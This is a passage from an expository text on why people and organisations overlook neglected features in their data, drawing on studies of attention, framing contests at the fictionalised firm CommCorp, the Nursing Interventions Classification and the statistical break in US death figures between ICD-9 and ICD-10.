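Now suppose he misjudges demand at the price he actually charges, and sells only 95 of the 100 bagels he bakes each day. This costs him only the $2 a day he spent on the five unsold bagels, but he sees the leftovers every evening and his takings are always lower than he expected.

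The economist Steven Levitt studied a bagel business whose owner, also a trained economist, baked sensible quantities but consistently charged the wrong price. Levitt attributed this to a lack of feedback. But he found the mistake in the owner's own records, so the owner could have found it too.

The economists prove that for any mistaken belief of this kind, there is some situation in which it is both costly and stable. Their proof uses a rather artificial situation, with a heavy penalty for ever changing one's mind. It shows that costly errors aren't guaranteed to come to light, but not that cost makes no difference in ordinary life. A big loss may well lead someone to call in an accountant, for example. The economists also cite experiments by Enke and colleagues in which very high stakes did not significantly reduce several common errors of judgement, including the neglect of base rates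 that the project task was about.

### Adding up the record

Someone who believes in a miracle cure for baldness will eventually notice that they are still buying it and still bald. Someone who believes in a miracle cure for colds may never notice that it doesn't work, because colds go away anyway. The theory predicts that people are more likely to discover an error when their task requires them to keep track of results over time. A person who asks only "do I want to go to the gym today?" can skip it for months without learning how weak their resolve is, because the question doesn't require counting the days they skipped.

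A record helps someone notice a neglected feature only if they have a reason to consult it. A forgetful patient who writes down every pill learns nothing about her memory unless she also reads the diary. In the theory, giving someone permanent access to all past data makes no difference to whether their error is stable. If their memory is imperfect, it can even make things worse, because a person who can look everything up later has less reason to notice it now. The fault log with no code for overheating held the dates of all 400 faults, but somebody still needed a reason to count them by season.

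Poor feedback can sometimes help for the same reason. Gagnon-Bartsch et al. describe a new employee who asks several colleagues for advice and doesn't realise that they all talk to one another. If she always finds out whether the advice was good, she can judge each colleague separately, and she keeps trusting their agreement too much. If she seldom finds out, she has to compare the colleagues with one another, and then she notices that they are repeating the same opinion.

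The experiment with projects supports part of this. When the researchers added up the results in a table and made participants copy the figures back every 20 rounds, the informed group's average answer fell to 44 per cent. But the researchers had chosen which figures to add up, just as Hanna and colleagues chose to name pod size in the summaries they gave farmers. So the experiment shows that people can use the right total when they are given it, but not how often an ordinary review of the records would reveal a feature that nobody was looking for.

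### Handing the question to someone else

Someone who delegates a decision no longer does the work that might have revealed a mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues imagine a ride-hailing firm that lets an algorithm set its prices. Many customers mostly ignore the cents in a fare, so demand drops suddenly when the price goes from $14.99 to $15.00. The firm's managers don't know this, and the algorithm is designed as if demand fell smoothly as prices rose. If the managers had to study sales to set each price, they might notice the drop. With the algorithm, they don't need to look at sales, so they may miss it.

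The economists prove that if a person can delegate a decision to something that answers only the question they asked, there is always a way for their error to survive. The result applies equally to a consultant or a junior colleague who answers only what the manager asked. But delegation doesn't always preserve errors. A curious analyst, or a program that also reports where its forecasts were furthest out, might find the drop at $15 sooner than the managers would.

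Nobody seems to have tested this directly either. The closest thing to a test is the locked-in answers, because the computer carried on with whatever the participant had decided. Twelve informed participants stayed with the 80 and 20 answers for all 200 rounds, locking in at round 61 on average. But they locked in because they were content with their answers, so they might have kept them anyway.

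### Newcomers and outsiders

The theory gives an unusual reason for valuing newcomers. They may notice a mistake because they don't yet know something that is true.

Suppose the bagel seller hires a consultant, and both believe a quiet town buys 100 bagels at $1 and 50 at $1.50, while a busy town buys 120 and 100. The seller knows this town is quiet, so he has no reason to look at sales at the higher price. The consultant has just arrived and has to work out which kind of town it is, so she looks up the few weeks when he charged $1.50. She finds sales of 100 at $1 and 90 at $1.50, which fits neither description. She started with the same mistake about prices as the seller, and found it only because she had to check something he already knew.

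Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why people often see other people's faults more easily than their own. An employee who is sure he works best in the afternoon doesn't monitor his output, but a colleague who wants to know when to work with him does, and she may discover that he gets little done at any hour. They also see value in a devil's advocate, even one who argues for something false, because disproving the false claim can make people look at data that contradict their own view.

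The uninformed students are fair evidence for this, since they lacked a true fact and learned more from the results. Evidence from real outsiders is harder to interpret. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had failed to solve in their own laboratories. The firms published the problems to a network of up to 80,000 scientists, without naming a preferred method, and judged the entries blind. More than 12,000 scientists showed interest. The further scientists rated their own field from the problem's field, the more likely they were to win. Women did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women being further from the scientific establishment.

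These outsiders probably succeeded because they had extra knowledge, whereas the consultant was helped by a gap in hers. Jeppesen and Lakhani think the outsiders brought other ways of representing a problem and other methods for solving it. In one of their examples, a physicist used the principles of electromagnetism to solve what a firm had thought was a chemistry problem.

The firms had also identified their problems, described them in writing and decided what would count as a solution. The study therefore doesn't show that outsiders would have spotted a problem the firms had overlooked. And because the firms' own chemists had already failed, the usual chemical approaches may have been exhausted before any outsider saw the problems. An expert might do better on a fresh problem.

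Newcomers' advantage is also limited because they can find the right answer without understanding why it is right. At the end of their experiment, Esponda and colleagues gave both groups a new problem in which 95 per cent of projects succeeded and the test was 85 per cent accurate, and told everyone these figures. Of the students who had first worked without figures, 47 per cent ignored the success rate, compared with 25 per cent of those who had been informed from the start. The second group had seen their first answer fail, and some had apparently learned what was wrong with it. Even this lesson often doesn't carry over to new problems. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) found only weak evidence that people apply a correction to a similar problem with different numbers.

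Newcomers can also explain away what they see. If the consultant thought demand in the town might vary from month to month, she could put the odd sales figures down to a good month, but someone who knew demand was steady couldn't. In the theory, knowing a true fact hinders discovery if the person would otherwise have had to work it out from the data, but it helps if it rules out a way to explain the data away.

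Finally, a newcomer who is as certain as the experienced staff has no reason to look for what they missed. A consultant from the same trade may arrive with that certainty or pick it up from colleagues in the first week. This suggests letting newcomers go through the records before anyone briefs them. They will waste some time rediscovering what everybody knows, and they should not make decisions alone during that time. The uninformed students' first answers were nearly as far from the truth as the informed group's, and the uninformed students took about 100 rounds to get close.

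### Breakdowns and disputes

Bowker and Star observed that people hardly notice the classifications they depend on until one breaks down or someone disputes it. Before the late 1990s, for example, few people outside computing knew that many programs stored the year as two digits. Most learned this when it became clear that the programs might mistake 2000 for 1900.

The theory of attention helps explain why a breakdown has this effect. People who normally need to know only that a system works now need to know how it works, so they look at things they had ignored. A news story about spoiled jam can have a similar effect on a shopper, and a market crisis can have one on a whole firm.

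However, a category can leave out something important without ever breaking down. The clerks who added up death certificates produced a table every year, whether or not "heart failure" included cases of syphilis, so the table, like the cold medicine, always seemed to work.

A dispute can expose such omissions because it supplies an alternative and makes somebody defend the existing category. When Americans of mixed race asked for a new box on the census, officials and civil rights groups had to explain what the old boxes were for. But a dispute requires somebody who knows about the category, objects to it and can make themselves heard. When a death certificate left out syphilis, the patient couldn't object, and the family may have welcomed the mistake.

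Bowker and Star's observation doesn't show how often a breakdown passes without anyone questioning the categories, but Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give a reason to expect that this happens a lot. They accept that people notice some striking events whatever they believe, and that even people who had never heard of nuclear weapons would notice a mushroom cloud. But one event is seldom enough to overturn a belief, and the things people miss are usually patterns across many events, none of which is very surprising by itself.

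The message telling students that their first answers were wrong was a small breakdown that worked very well. It came from a source they had no reason to doubt and referred to one particular answer. Real breakdowns are seldom so clear. When the shuttle launched in April 1985 came back with the worst O-ring damage so far, the engineers at Marshall and Thiokol knew that something had gone wrong, but they blamed the leak test and the flights continued.

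## Getting a different reading of the situation accepted

Thiokol's engineers had linked cold weather to leaking O-rings, and Rodney Rocha's team suspected that the foam had damaged *Columbia*'s wing. Both groups had noticed the feature that mattered, but they couldn't get the managers to act on it. Sarah Kaplan's *Framing Contests* (2008) follows similar arguments inside a company deciding where to spend its money after a market crash. Kaplan calls such an argument a *framing contest*, in which people with different frames each try to get the group to act on theirs.

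### Six decisions at CommCorp

CommCorp is an invented name for a communications equipment maker that grew quickly in the 1990s by selling fibre-optic equipment to telephone companies, which it called carriers. The market began to slow in 2001 and then collapsed, and CommCorp laid off staff and cut budgets. Kaplan spent eight months of 2002 with the group that developed its new technology, conducted 80 formal interviews and sat in on 33 meetings. She followed two projects through six funding decisions. Staff fought over five of the six, and senior managers put off two of those five.

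Nobody could settle these arguments by looking up the answer. One marketing manager had ten years' experience, subscribed to at least 25 magazines and studied for about three hours a day, but had not seen the crash coming. *Temporal Work in Strategy Making* (Kaplan and Orlikowski, 2013), a later paper that uses the same fieldwork but covers five projects, includes this example and reports that estimates of the future market for one optical switch ranged from millions of dollars to several billion.

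The project that caused the longest fight was called Last Mile, after the stretch of line between a telephone network and the customer's building. A senior scientist whom Kaplan calls Hugh proposed that CommCorp respond to the crash by investing heavily in fibre for that stretch.

### What is wrong, and what would fix it

The *diagnostic frame* is the part of a frame that defines the problem, and the *prognostic frame* is the part that defines what kind of solution fits. The terms come from research on social movements, whose organisers have to persuade people both that something is wrong and that a particular remedy would help.

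Hugh's diagnosis was that carriers had stopped buying because homes and offices had slow connections and couldn't send or receive enough traffic to fill the fast lines in the core of the network. His prognosis was optical technology, including a system he had already prototyped. His opponents in marketing and economic analysis thought customers didn't want more capacity, since nobody could name an application that would use it. They favored cheaper equipment for carriers' existing copper lines, or no project at all.

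People can agree on the problem but disagree about what can be done. Altmann (2016), in *When Shared Frames Become Contested*, spent 16 months studying managers at a large maker of medical devices. They agreed on the challenges the company faced but disagreed fundamentally about what it could do in response, so a manager who collected more evidence of the challenges would probably have been wasting time.

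Kaplan traces people's frames to their training, their careers, the projects they had worked on and their function in the company. The tests on executives give only modest support to the idea that a manager's department determines what the manager notices. Kaplan inferred people's frames partly from what they said in interviews and meetings, which makes it hard to separate a frame from the arguments it is supposed to explain. There is some independent evidence of Hugh's frame, because he had built his optical prototype before anyone proposed Last Mile.

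### 238 pages of slides

Hugh's frame guided which data he looked for, and his slides grew from 119 pages to 238 as the argument went on. Meanwhile, the marketing team built the opposite case. They argued that other companies were ahead, that CommCorp had recently left a similar business, and that it was used to selling a few expensive systems to a few large customers, whereas last-mile equipment had to be cheap and sell in large numbers. One participant recalled the marketing staff saying that each line would need only 100 kilobits (presumably per second) for the foreseeable future.

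Doubling the number of slides didn't win Hugh's opponents over. Evidence that fibre works well doesn't answer the objection that nobody will buy it. Hugh needed evidence of demand, but there was little in 2002 because the uses that might create that demand did not yet exist.

When the data didn't settle the matter, people began to argue about who was entitled to an opinion. In Kaplan's account, each side tried to build up its own standing and that of its frame while undermining the other's. Some opponents worried that Last Mile was another "optical playground", which implied that the engineers wanted to keep their toys. Hugh walked out of one session because he felt unable to counter the efforts to stop the project. The marketing director held a series of long meetings, which he called the "meat grinder", to blend the different views, but this failed. The Review Board, the senior managers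 who approved projects, put off the decision and told the team to resolve its differences.

Rocha lost a similar argument at NASA, which didn't treat the engineers' uncertainty about the damage as a "requirement" for pictures unless someone with the right standing adopted it.

### Four ways to realign a frame

Some contests ended in a decision because somebody changed their own frame enough to win over the opponents, or at least to stop them objecting. *Framing Contests* uses four ways of doing this from a 1986 paper on social movements by the sociologist David Snow and colleagues. Suppose, for example, that a technician has discovered the overheating in the made-up fault log and wants money for better ventilation.

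- *Bridging* connects the proposal to a compatible concern that other people already have. The technician tells the safety officer, who worries about fires, that the same machines are running hot.
- *Amplifying* makes more of a value that everyone already shares. The company has always promised its customers that it never closes in summer, and the technician reminds the managers of that promise.
- *Extending* stretches the proposal to cover something that other people want. The office staff have complained about noise, so the technician asks for quieter fans.
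- *Transforming* changes what the proposal is about. The technician stops calling it a ventilation project and presents it as a way to reduce the repair bill.

In a 2009 interview with the Rotman School of Management, Kaplan gave an example of transforming at CommCorp. An executive who had described a project as "cool technology" began to describe it as meeting the needs of a business unit, one of the divisions that sold products to customers. Kaplan says the work stays much the same and only the description changes.

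The Last Mile project also changed. The Review Board gave it some initial money in June 2002, when Hugh's argument about the bottleneck seemed promising, but could not reach a decision in July. By September, Hugh and a colleague had recast the project as support for a single product line in an existing business unit, and the board approved a small investment. According to Kaplan and Orlikowski, the team reached agreement only after the engineers gave up their commitment to optics and accepted other ways to provide fast connections.

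The supporters gave up the size of the project and the technology that had been their reason for proposing it, but kept the idea that CommCorp should do something about the last mile. A person in Hugh's position might call that a success or a polite defeat, depending on which part mattered more to them. It helps to decide which part that is before reframing a proposal. The technician can drop the word "ventilation" without harm, but if the managers approve a "repair savings project" that buys cheaper circuit boards, the equipment will keep overheating.

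### Everyone else has a frame

Kaplan found that people at CommCorp could describe other people's frames but didn't recognise their own. Outsiders said that the engineers on one project had a "bubble mindset", and one participant complained that marketing staff lacked vision. In the Rotman interview, Kaplan says people believe that they see things as they are and that anyone who sees something different must be biased.

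In a 2002 study by Emily Pronin and colleagues, people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Even after reading that most people overrate themselves, most of those who had rated themselves favorably still said their ratings were accurate.

Telling an opponent that they are trapped in a frame is therefore a poor tactic. The opponent will probably think the same of the person saying it, and may be right. Asking what they would expect to see if they were wrong is usually more productive. Hugh's opponents could have answered that carriers would start asking for faster lines, and both sides could have watched for that.

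### Frames or interests?

A sceptic could explain the CommCorp dispute without frames. Hugh's research depended on optics, and his opponents' departments would have had to share a shrinking budget with an expensive project. On this account, people fought for their own budgets and jobs, and talked about "the future of broadband" because it sounded better.

Economists can explain a good deal of conflict by people's differing interests. Gans's *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* models a firm in which some departments gain from a new technology and others lose, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can impose costs on the firm. Often some people would be aggrieved if the firm adopted the technology and others if it rejected it, so the firm probably can't avoid these costs either way. The model predicts a fight even if everyone sees the situation the same way, so the five contested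 decisions at CommCorp are not in themselves evidence for frames.

Kaplan replies that people need a frame to work out what their interests are. If two ambitious engineers both want a secure career, the one who thinks the optical market will recover has an interest in staying with optics, and the one who thinks it is finished has an interest in leaving. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Kaplan also replies that people at CommCorp had many interests, such as getting promoted, keeping their job, being seen as an expert, working on exciting projects and helping their department. These sometimes conflicted, and only some were relevant to a particular decision. Knowing that someone is selfish doesn't tell an observer which of these interests they will pursue.

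The reply works best where people are unsure what will happen, and less well for somebody who knows they are about to lose a budget. Kaplan and Orlikowski describe Last Mile as an attempt to save the optical research that CommCorp had cut from another project, by blaming the crash on weak demand instead of an oversupply of optics. That explanation sounds more like a tactic than a sincere diagnosis, although Hugh may well have believed it.

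The approval in September doesn't settle the matter either. Opponents may have agreed because the new description fitted how they saw the company, or because a small project for one product line no longer threatened anyone's budget. Since the description and the stakes changed together, separating their effects would take an experiment in which managers were randomly assigned to read different descriptions of a project with the same cost and beneficiaries. Kaplan's statistical study of communications companies accounted for incentives, so it is better evidence that managers' attention has an effect of its own.

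### An opening in a crisis

Kaplan argues that uncertainty gives new people a chance to gain influence. In ordinary times a company's usual frame is built into its budgets and routines, and few people need to defend it. At CommCorp, engineers had traditionally decided what to develop, and marketing's job was to sell it. After the crash, the marketing staff's figures began to influence decisions.

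Lightwave, a project to develop a new optical switch, shows how one unwelcome finding got through. Kaplan and Orlikowski report that the Review Board renewed its funding in December 2001, mainly because nobody had an alternative, but made the team agree to track market estimates and change direction if demand fell further. A marketing manager, whom they call George Arden, doubted the project. He "let it go", in his words, but kept watching for developments. Later, the head of the group asked the project's leaders at a meeting what their strategy was. That prompted Arden to prepare an analysis showing that the market was much smaller than they had assumed.

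The argument went on for months. In May 2002 the board halved the project's funding, and in November it withdrew the rest. Arden had several advantages that Rocha lacked. Sales kept falling, so every new estimate supported him, and the project's own team had already agreed that falling demand would be a reason to change course. The head of the group, who had also begun to have doubts, made the decision easier to accept by describing the group as an investment fund that naturally drops some of its projects. He said the group was putting Lightwave in "cryostasis" and asked what it would take to restart it. Engineers who still believed in optics could go along with this without admitting they had been wrong.

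The victory was slow. If the cut in May took effect at once, CommCorp funded Lightwave at the full rate for five months and at half for six between the renewal and the closure, the equivalent of eight months' full funding. But one engineering director thought the company had moved too fast, because it might lose its lead if the market recovered.

A crisis doesn't always make people reconsider their views. Kaplan and Orlikowski found that another project team, called Multiservice, hardly questioned its commitment to optics for most of the year, even though the same market was collapsing. Its leader kept finding reasons not to present the project to the committee that might have rejected it. He once wrote that the e-mail announcing the meeting must have got lost. The project won funding after a newcomer joined the team as a second leader and the two found a carrier willing to test the technology.

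Kaplan's advice about speed is a little hard to reconcile with the case. In the Rotman School of Management interview, Kaplan says that a company in a market crisis can't spend months debating what to do, but that a company facing rapid technological change should take the time to argue. CommCorp was in both situations, and spent about a year arguing. A more usable rule might be to ask what the company would lose with each month of delay and whether it can reverse the decision later. Halving Lightwave's budget in May decided part of the question early.

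### What later studies add

Kaplan acknowledges the limits of studying one company, CommCorp, in an extreme year. The crisis made frames easier to observe, but it may also have made the contests between them fiercer than usual. Kaplan also said it would take years to learn whether the company had chosen well. The 2013 paper draws on the same months in the same company, so it isn't a second test.

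*Entrepreneurship in Regulated Markets* (Gurses and Ozcan, 2015) compares two attempts to introduce pay television in the United States, one that failed and one that succeeded. The cable operators, who succeeded, initially presented their service in a way that fitted the regulators' dominant frame. This gave the regulators a favourable first opinion of cable, and the cable companies grew while established broadcasters worked to change it. Comparing a failure with a success is more informative than studying a success alone, but with only two attempts, other differences between them could also explain the result.

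Reischauer, Engelmann and Hoffmann studied a European carmaker whose suppliers and partners were at risk of being lured away by large technology companies. Their study, summarised in the Journal of Management Studies' *Big Tech Challenges Your Ecosystem?*, found that the carmaker described the future of its industry to these firms in terms taken from public policy debates and did not rely on the promise of higher profits. In *Frame flexibility*, Raffaelli, Glynn and Tushman (2019) argue that established firms often reject major innovations because top managers can't stretch their idea of what the product is, or can't make the innovation feel like something their company would do. They propose this as a factor alongside technical and economic ones.

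Other researchers have studied people below top management. Fox, Kullik and Hölzle (2024), in *Managerial framing in light of discontinuous change*, sorted middle and frontline managers at one established firm into evolutionists, revolutionists and mediators according to how they saw the change. CommCorp seems to have been short of mediators, and the "meat grinder" was an attempt to use meetings to do the mediators' job. An ethnography by Bjerregaard follows information-systems specialists at a global manufacturer. Managers often don't treat such specialists as strategy makers, and the specialists had to keep reframing and pitching their projects to hold on to the influence they had gained.

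Putra (2025), in *Navigating uncertainty in a nascent ecosystem*, connects shifts in managers' frames with an established firm's changing platform strategy. Luyckx, Dufays and Van Laer (2026), in *Hegemonic stabilization through framing contests*, studied how the media judged NewB, a Belgian cooperative that tried to set up an ethical bank. In their view, framing contests can stabilise the dominant view, so open argument may not give an unusual reading a better chance. Two of the three researchers disclose that they are members of NewB.

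These studies are hard to combine. In *Framing Innovation Success, Failure and Transformation*, Reynolds, O'Dochartaigh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on how people frame innovations and found it scattered across several fields that define and measure their terms inconsistently. Most of the studies are also accounts of particular companies, so they describe well what people do in a framing contest but can't show how often a given tactic works.

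### Making the case for an unwelcome finding

Someone who has found a neglected feature can still learn from CommCorp to find out which part of the frame the other side rejects before collecting more evidence. If the managers accept that machines are overheating but think fans are too expensive, the technician needs a price rather than a second temperature chart. If they don't accept that heat is the problem, the technician could ask them to choose ten broken machines and say in advance what they expect the cause to be.

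Evidence from someone whose standing is not in dispute helps more than a longer presentation. The Multiservice team got its money after a customer agreed to a trial. Rocha might have done better if a manager with the authority to state a "requirement" had asked for the pictures, although several managers had already said they had no such requirement. The person with the finding may dislike relying on someone else's authority, but without it the discussion often becomes an argument about their own authority.

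Timing also affects whether people accept a different reading. Arden's doubts had little effect in December but a large one by May. The best time for the technician to raise the overheating is probably during the summer, while the repair bill is on the manager's desk. Waiting is a bad tactic when the danger is immediate, as it was for Thiokol's engineers on the night before the launch.

If the decision goes the wrong way, it's worth asking people before the meeting ends to agree to look again if a certain thing happens. People who reject a finding will often agree to this, partly because they don't expect the thing to happen. In December, the Lightwave team could promise to change direction if demand fell without giving anything up, but by May the promise was hard to get out of.

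Managers who want to hear unwelcome findings can make such arguments easier to start. Kaplan recommends provoking framing contests, particularly in successful companies, because people there have usually learned the same frame from the company's success. The practical advice, reported in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, is to replace two-hour brainstorming sessions with a series of meetings separate from the regular operating targets, leaving time in between to collect new data, visit other divisions and think. No one has tested this advice against a company that made its decisions quickly and quietly. The interview cites IBM as a company that failed to argue, saying its top managers thought of personal computers as toys or accessories to large machines. But IBM began selling its own personal computer in 1981, so somebody there had clearly made the opposite case and won at least part of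 the argument.

### The better framer can be wrong

According to *Framing Contests*, the people most skilled at framing shaped the frame that prevailed at CommCorp. This is close to circular if the evidence of their skill is that they won. It is also uncomfortable if true, because being good at framing doesn't make a person right about the market.

Kaplan and Orlikowski found that people settled on an account when it was coherent (it connected the company's past, present and future), plausible (it fit what they knew of the market and the company's abilities) and acceptable (it reduced conflict among those involved). Accuracy was not a criterion, because nobody in 2002 could check a forecast for 2010. The leader of one project said of the limits he had imposed on it, "It may not be the right direction, but it gets us moving."

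The two researchers go further and argue that a forecast should be judged by which choices it opens up or rules out, not by whether it is accurate. This is reasonable for markets, where a company that believes in a product may invest enough to make it succeed. They also borrow organisational theorist Karl Weick's remark that "any map will do" when people have to act under uncertainty. Weick used to illustrate this with soldiers lost in the Alps who found their way back with a map that turned out to be of the Pyrenees. But the story is weak evidence, because soldiers who died following a wrong map couldn't have reported it.

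The argument is weakest where the facts don't depend on what anybody believes. NASA's account of foam as a maintenance problem passed all three tests because it fitted the agency's history of safe landings, seemed plausible to experienced managers, and let everybody avoid a fight over the schedule. But the account was wrong, and commitment to it could not have protected the wing from the foam.

Hugh's opponents had asked what anyone would do with a faster line. In 2005 YouTube opened, and Verizon began selling fibre connections to homes. The estimate of 100 kilobits per line was soon much too low, so Hugh seems to have been right about the demand. That doesn't prove CommCorp should have backed the larger project. It was short of money in 2002 and might not have lasted until the customers arrived, and other firms were ahead of it.

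A group can partly protect itself by writing down, during the argument, what each side expects to happen and by when. Hugh could have predicted when the first application that needed fibre would appear, and his opponents could have named the level of traffic that would change their minds. Then somebody has to look at the note on that date, preferably a person who took neither side.

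## Changing the categories and what it costs

Even if the technician wins money for better ventilation, the made-up fault log still has no code for overheating. The next machine to overheat will be recorded as a hardware, software or user fault, as before. Somebody has to change the categories to keep a neglected feature in the records.

Overheating caused 60 of the 400 faults in that log, or 15 per cent, and its share was the same under every code. The technician could change the log in four ways. The table is based on everybody using the new version correctly.

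| Change | Overheating faults it reveals | Effect on the old totals |
|---|---|---|
| Split "hardware" into "hardware, heat" and "hardware, other" | 24 of 60 | None, because the two parts add up to the old code |
| Add a new code, "overheating" | 60 of 60 | Every old code drops by 15 per cent |
| Redraw all the codes, sorting faults by cause | 60 of 60 | Nobody can compare old and new totals without sorting the old cases again |
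| Keep the codes and add a tick box for heat | 60 of 60 | None |

Splitting a code works well for people who follow trends, but here it would miss the 36 cases filed under other codes. A new code would include them all, though the count of hardware faults would then drop from 160 to 136 without any machine working better, and somebody might credit a new supplier for the drop. Redrawing the categories makes sense when the log sorts cases by the wrong principle, such as by which part failed when the company wants to know why it failed.

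Every extra question on a form takes time to answer. At ten seconds a fault, the tick box would take the technicians just over an hour a year. At ten seconds a certificate, an extra box would have taken about 6,400 hours for the 2.3 million people who died in the United States in 1996. Doctors who already found the job boring might also have ticked whatever was quickest.

### Nursing and the price of the room

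Most hospital records had no categories for nurses' work, which was a bigger problem than a missing code. Hospitals often included nursing in the price of the room, and one nurse protested, "I am not a bed!" Bowker, Star and Spasser write in *Classifying Nursing Work* that hospitals also destroyed nursing records before other records after a patient left. A 1990 textbook explained that some hospitals removed nurses' notes from the file to make it less bulky, and destroyed them once the time limit for lawsuits had passed.

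Researchers at the University of Iowa, led by Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek, set out to name what nurses do. They drew up a preliminary list that separated *interventions*, such as helping a patient cough, from the smaller activities that make them up. A network of nursing researchers shortened the list and checked it with surveys and focus groups.

The result was the Nursing Interventions Classification, or NIC, which first appeared in May 1992 with 336 interventions in six domains and 26 classes. Each intervention has a name, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. Nurses at test sites then tried the categories and suggested others. The team had added about 50 by the time of the project's summary, *Nursing interventions classification (NIC)* (1995).

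Bowker and Star attended some of the project's meetings and interviewed many of the nurses involved. Team members told them that nurses stood in for physical therapists at weekends, but the payment sometimes went to the therapy department or the hospital, and sometimes nobody paid. A record of who gave each treatment would help the nursing department claim the money.

The team also left some work out on purpose. The first edition covered only care that nurses give directly to patients, because the team thought nurses would not take the list seriously otherwise. It therefore left out checking the resuscitation cart, which nurses do on every shift, and a hospital that paid by the list would have paid nothing for it. The second edition added such work. It also added leech therapy, which had enough research behind it for the first edition, but the team had held it back in case critics thought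 of medieval medicine. The team made these omissions with its critics and colleagues in mind, which fits Bowker and Star's claim that categories favour somebody's point of view.

### What would not fit on the list

The list includes humour, with fifteen activities such as finding out what the patient thinks is funny and whether they usually laugh or smile. But a nurse who jokes while changing a dressing can't say when the humour started and stopped, and a hospital would find it hard to bill for it.

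Reassurance is just as hard to code. Nurses calm patients while doing almost anything else, whatever the illness, sometimes by straightening the covers or moving a patient's hand closer to a button. A code could record that a nurse offered reassurance, but not whether the patient felt better.

Presenting a list as complete can make its omissions harder to notice. Bowker and colleagues point out that the records can't be used to find what the classification leaves out, because they contain only what the classification names. Somebody would have to read nurses' own notes or watch a shift to find the omissions. Project staff suspected that some nurses picked from the terms already on the screen instead of searching for the right one, much as doctors favour certain causes of death when filling in death certificates.

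### The cost of visibility

A manager can use the same record of nursing work to pay nurses or to replace them. Suppose a ward's records show nurses spending three hours a day feeding patients. The manager could give this job to cheaper assistants, and the records would show no loss. But a nurse who feeds a patient may also notice that he has become confused or has trouble swallowing, and the code for feeding doesn't include this. Bowker and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to take the supposedly unskilled tasks away from nurses. Detailed records also make it easier to supervise each nurse and leave nurses less room for judgement.

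The Iowa team dealt with this by standardising only part of the list. A hospital had to adopt the names and definitions unchanged, but it could make modest changes to the activities under them. Two hospitals could therefore compare how often their nurses used "Cough Enhancement" without anyone dictating each step. But the name may cover somewhat different work in each hospital.

Learning the list was also hard. Nurses at one test site compared the list and the site's new computer system to visiting a different foreign country every day, and said they had gone from being experts to being novices. In 1995 William Cody objected that the list used the language of only one school of thought and excluded the theorists who had given nursing its academic standing. The team replied that nursing had reached the point of abandoning those theories as its scientific basis.

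Bowker and colleagues' account is good evidence of what the list's makers hoped for and feared, but it doesn't measure whether hospitals that adopted the list paid nurses more, cut jobs or supervised them more closely.

The classification has kept growing. According to the University of Iowa College of Nursing, the eighth and latest edition of *Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC)* (edited by Wagner, Butcher and Clarke, 2023) has 614 interventions in 30 classes and seven domains, and users can propose changes. Other systems don't always have the latest version. The National Library of Medicine last updated the list in its Metathesaurus, a database that links medical vocabularies, in 2018.

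The list has had less effect on hospital bills. In the early 2020s, American hospitals still generally included nursing in the room charge. The codes can provide figures to support an argument about payment, but hospitals and insurers have to agree to base payment on them.

### Deaths that only changed category

The Iowa team had few earlier figures to keep comparable with new ones, but health statisticians have more than a century of them, and each new version of the international disease list makes comparison harder. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths from 1999 onwards. The switch raised the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000 and changed the rules for choosing one cause of death when a certificate lists several.

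Statisticians measured the break by *double coding*, which means sorting the same cases under both the old and the new categories. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, did this for 1.85 million deaths from 1996, which was 80 per cent of that year's total. They then calculated a *comparability ratio* for each cause:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new version ÷ deaths under the old version

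*Comparability ratio*, a reference page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives final ratios of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease, where 1 means no net change. For every 1,000 deaths that were counted under influenza and pneumonia in the old version, about 697 were counted there in the new one.

Pneumonia often kills people whom another illness has already weakened. The tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases treats it as a consequence of many more conditions, so a death certificate that lists both a stroke and pneumonia is now more likely to count as a stroke death. Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose because the ninth revision required a definite diagnosis, while the tenth counts any mention of Alzheimer's. Under the ninth, a death that a doctor attributed to "Alzheimer's-type dementia" went under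 presenile dementia, a separate category.

The published figures would have alarmed someone who didn't know this. The United States recorded 22,725 deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 1998 and 44,536 in 1999. The disease rose from the twelfth leading cause of death to the eighth, and CDC attributed the rise mainly to the new coding. The table compares the 1999 figure with three versions of the 1998 figure.

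| Figure used for 1998 | Deaths in 1998 | Deaths in 1999 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published count | 22,725 | 44,536 | 96% |
| Published count × 1.5812 | 35,933 | 44,536 | 24% |
| Alzheimer's and presenile dementia added together | 38,397 | 44,536 | 16% |

The second row uses the ratio in the standard way. But that ratio came from deaths in 1996, and doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often every year, so Anderson and colleagues warned that it would soon be too low. Adding the two old categories together, as they suggest, gives a ratio of about 1.69 for 1998. With that ratio, the change in coding explains nearly three quarters of the apparent rise. The rest, about 6,100 deaths, could come from an ageing population, more diagnoses or more disease.

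An adjustment can even reverse a trend. In Massachusetts, deaths from influenza and pneumonia seemed to fall between 1998 and 1999, but *Massachusetts Deaths 1999* shows a slight rise after the adjustment.

The ratio is a net figure, so a ratio of 1 could mean that no deaths moved or that equal numbers moved in and out of a category. CDC warns that the ratio may not suit particular age groups, races or sexes. Small categories can also change a lot. The early ratio for syphilis was 0.64, mostly because deaths from syphilis that had lasted a year or more moved to a code for the after-effects of infections. An official deciding whether to close a syphilis clinic would have needed to know about this change.

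Double coding takes a lot of work. The software rejected about a fifth of the 1996 certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of the rejected ones by hand when Anderson and colleagues published their first results. Double coding is also possible only if somebody has kept what the doctors originally wrote.

The eleventh revision will break the continuity of the figures again. It took effect internationally in January 2022, but each country decides when to switch. In early 2025 the World Health Organization counted 14 countries that had begun to collect or report data with it, while about 130 countries and territories were at some stage of adopting it. More have probably started since. CDC's page, updated in September 2026, still gives ratios only for the change from the ninth revision to the tenth, which suggests that American death statistics do not yet use the eleventh.

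### A box for Middle Eastern or North African

Statisticians could code the same deaths under both the old and new categories because the death certificates stayed the same. Race and ethnicity figures depend on people's own answers, and a new form can change those answers as well as the categories.

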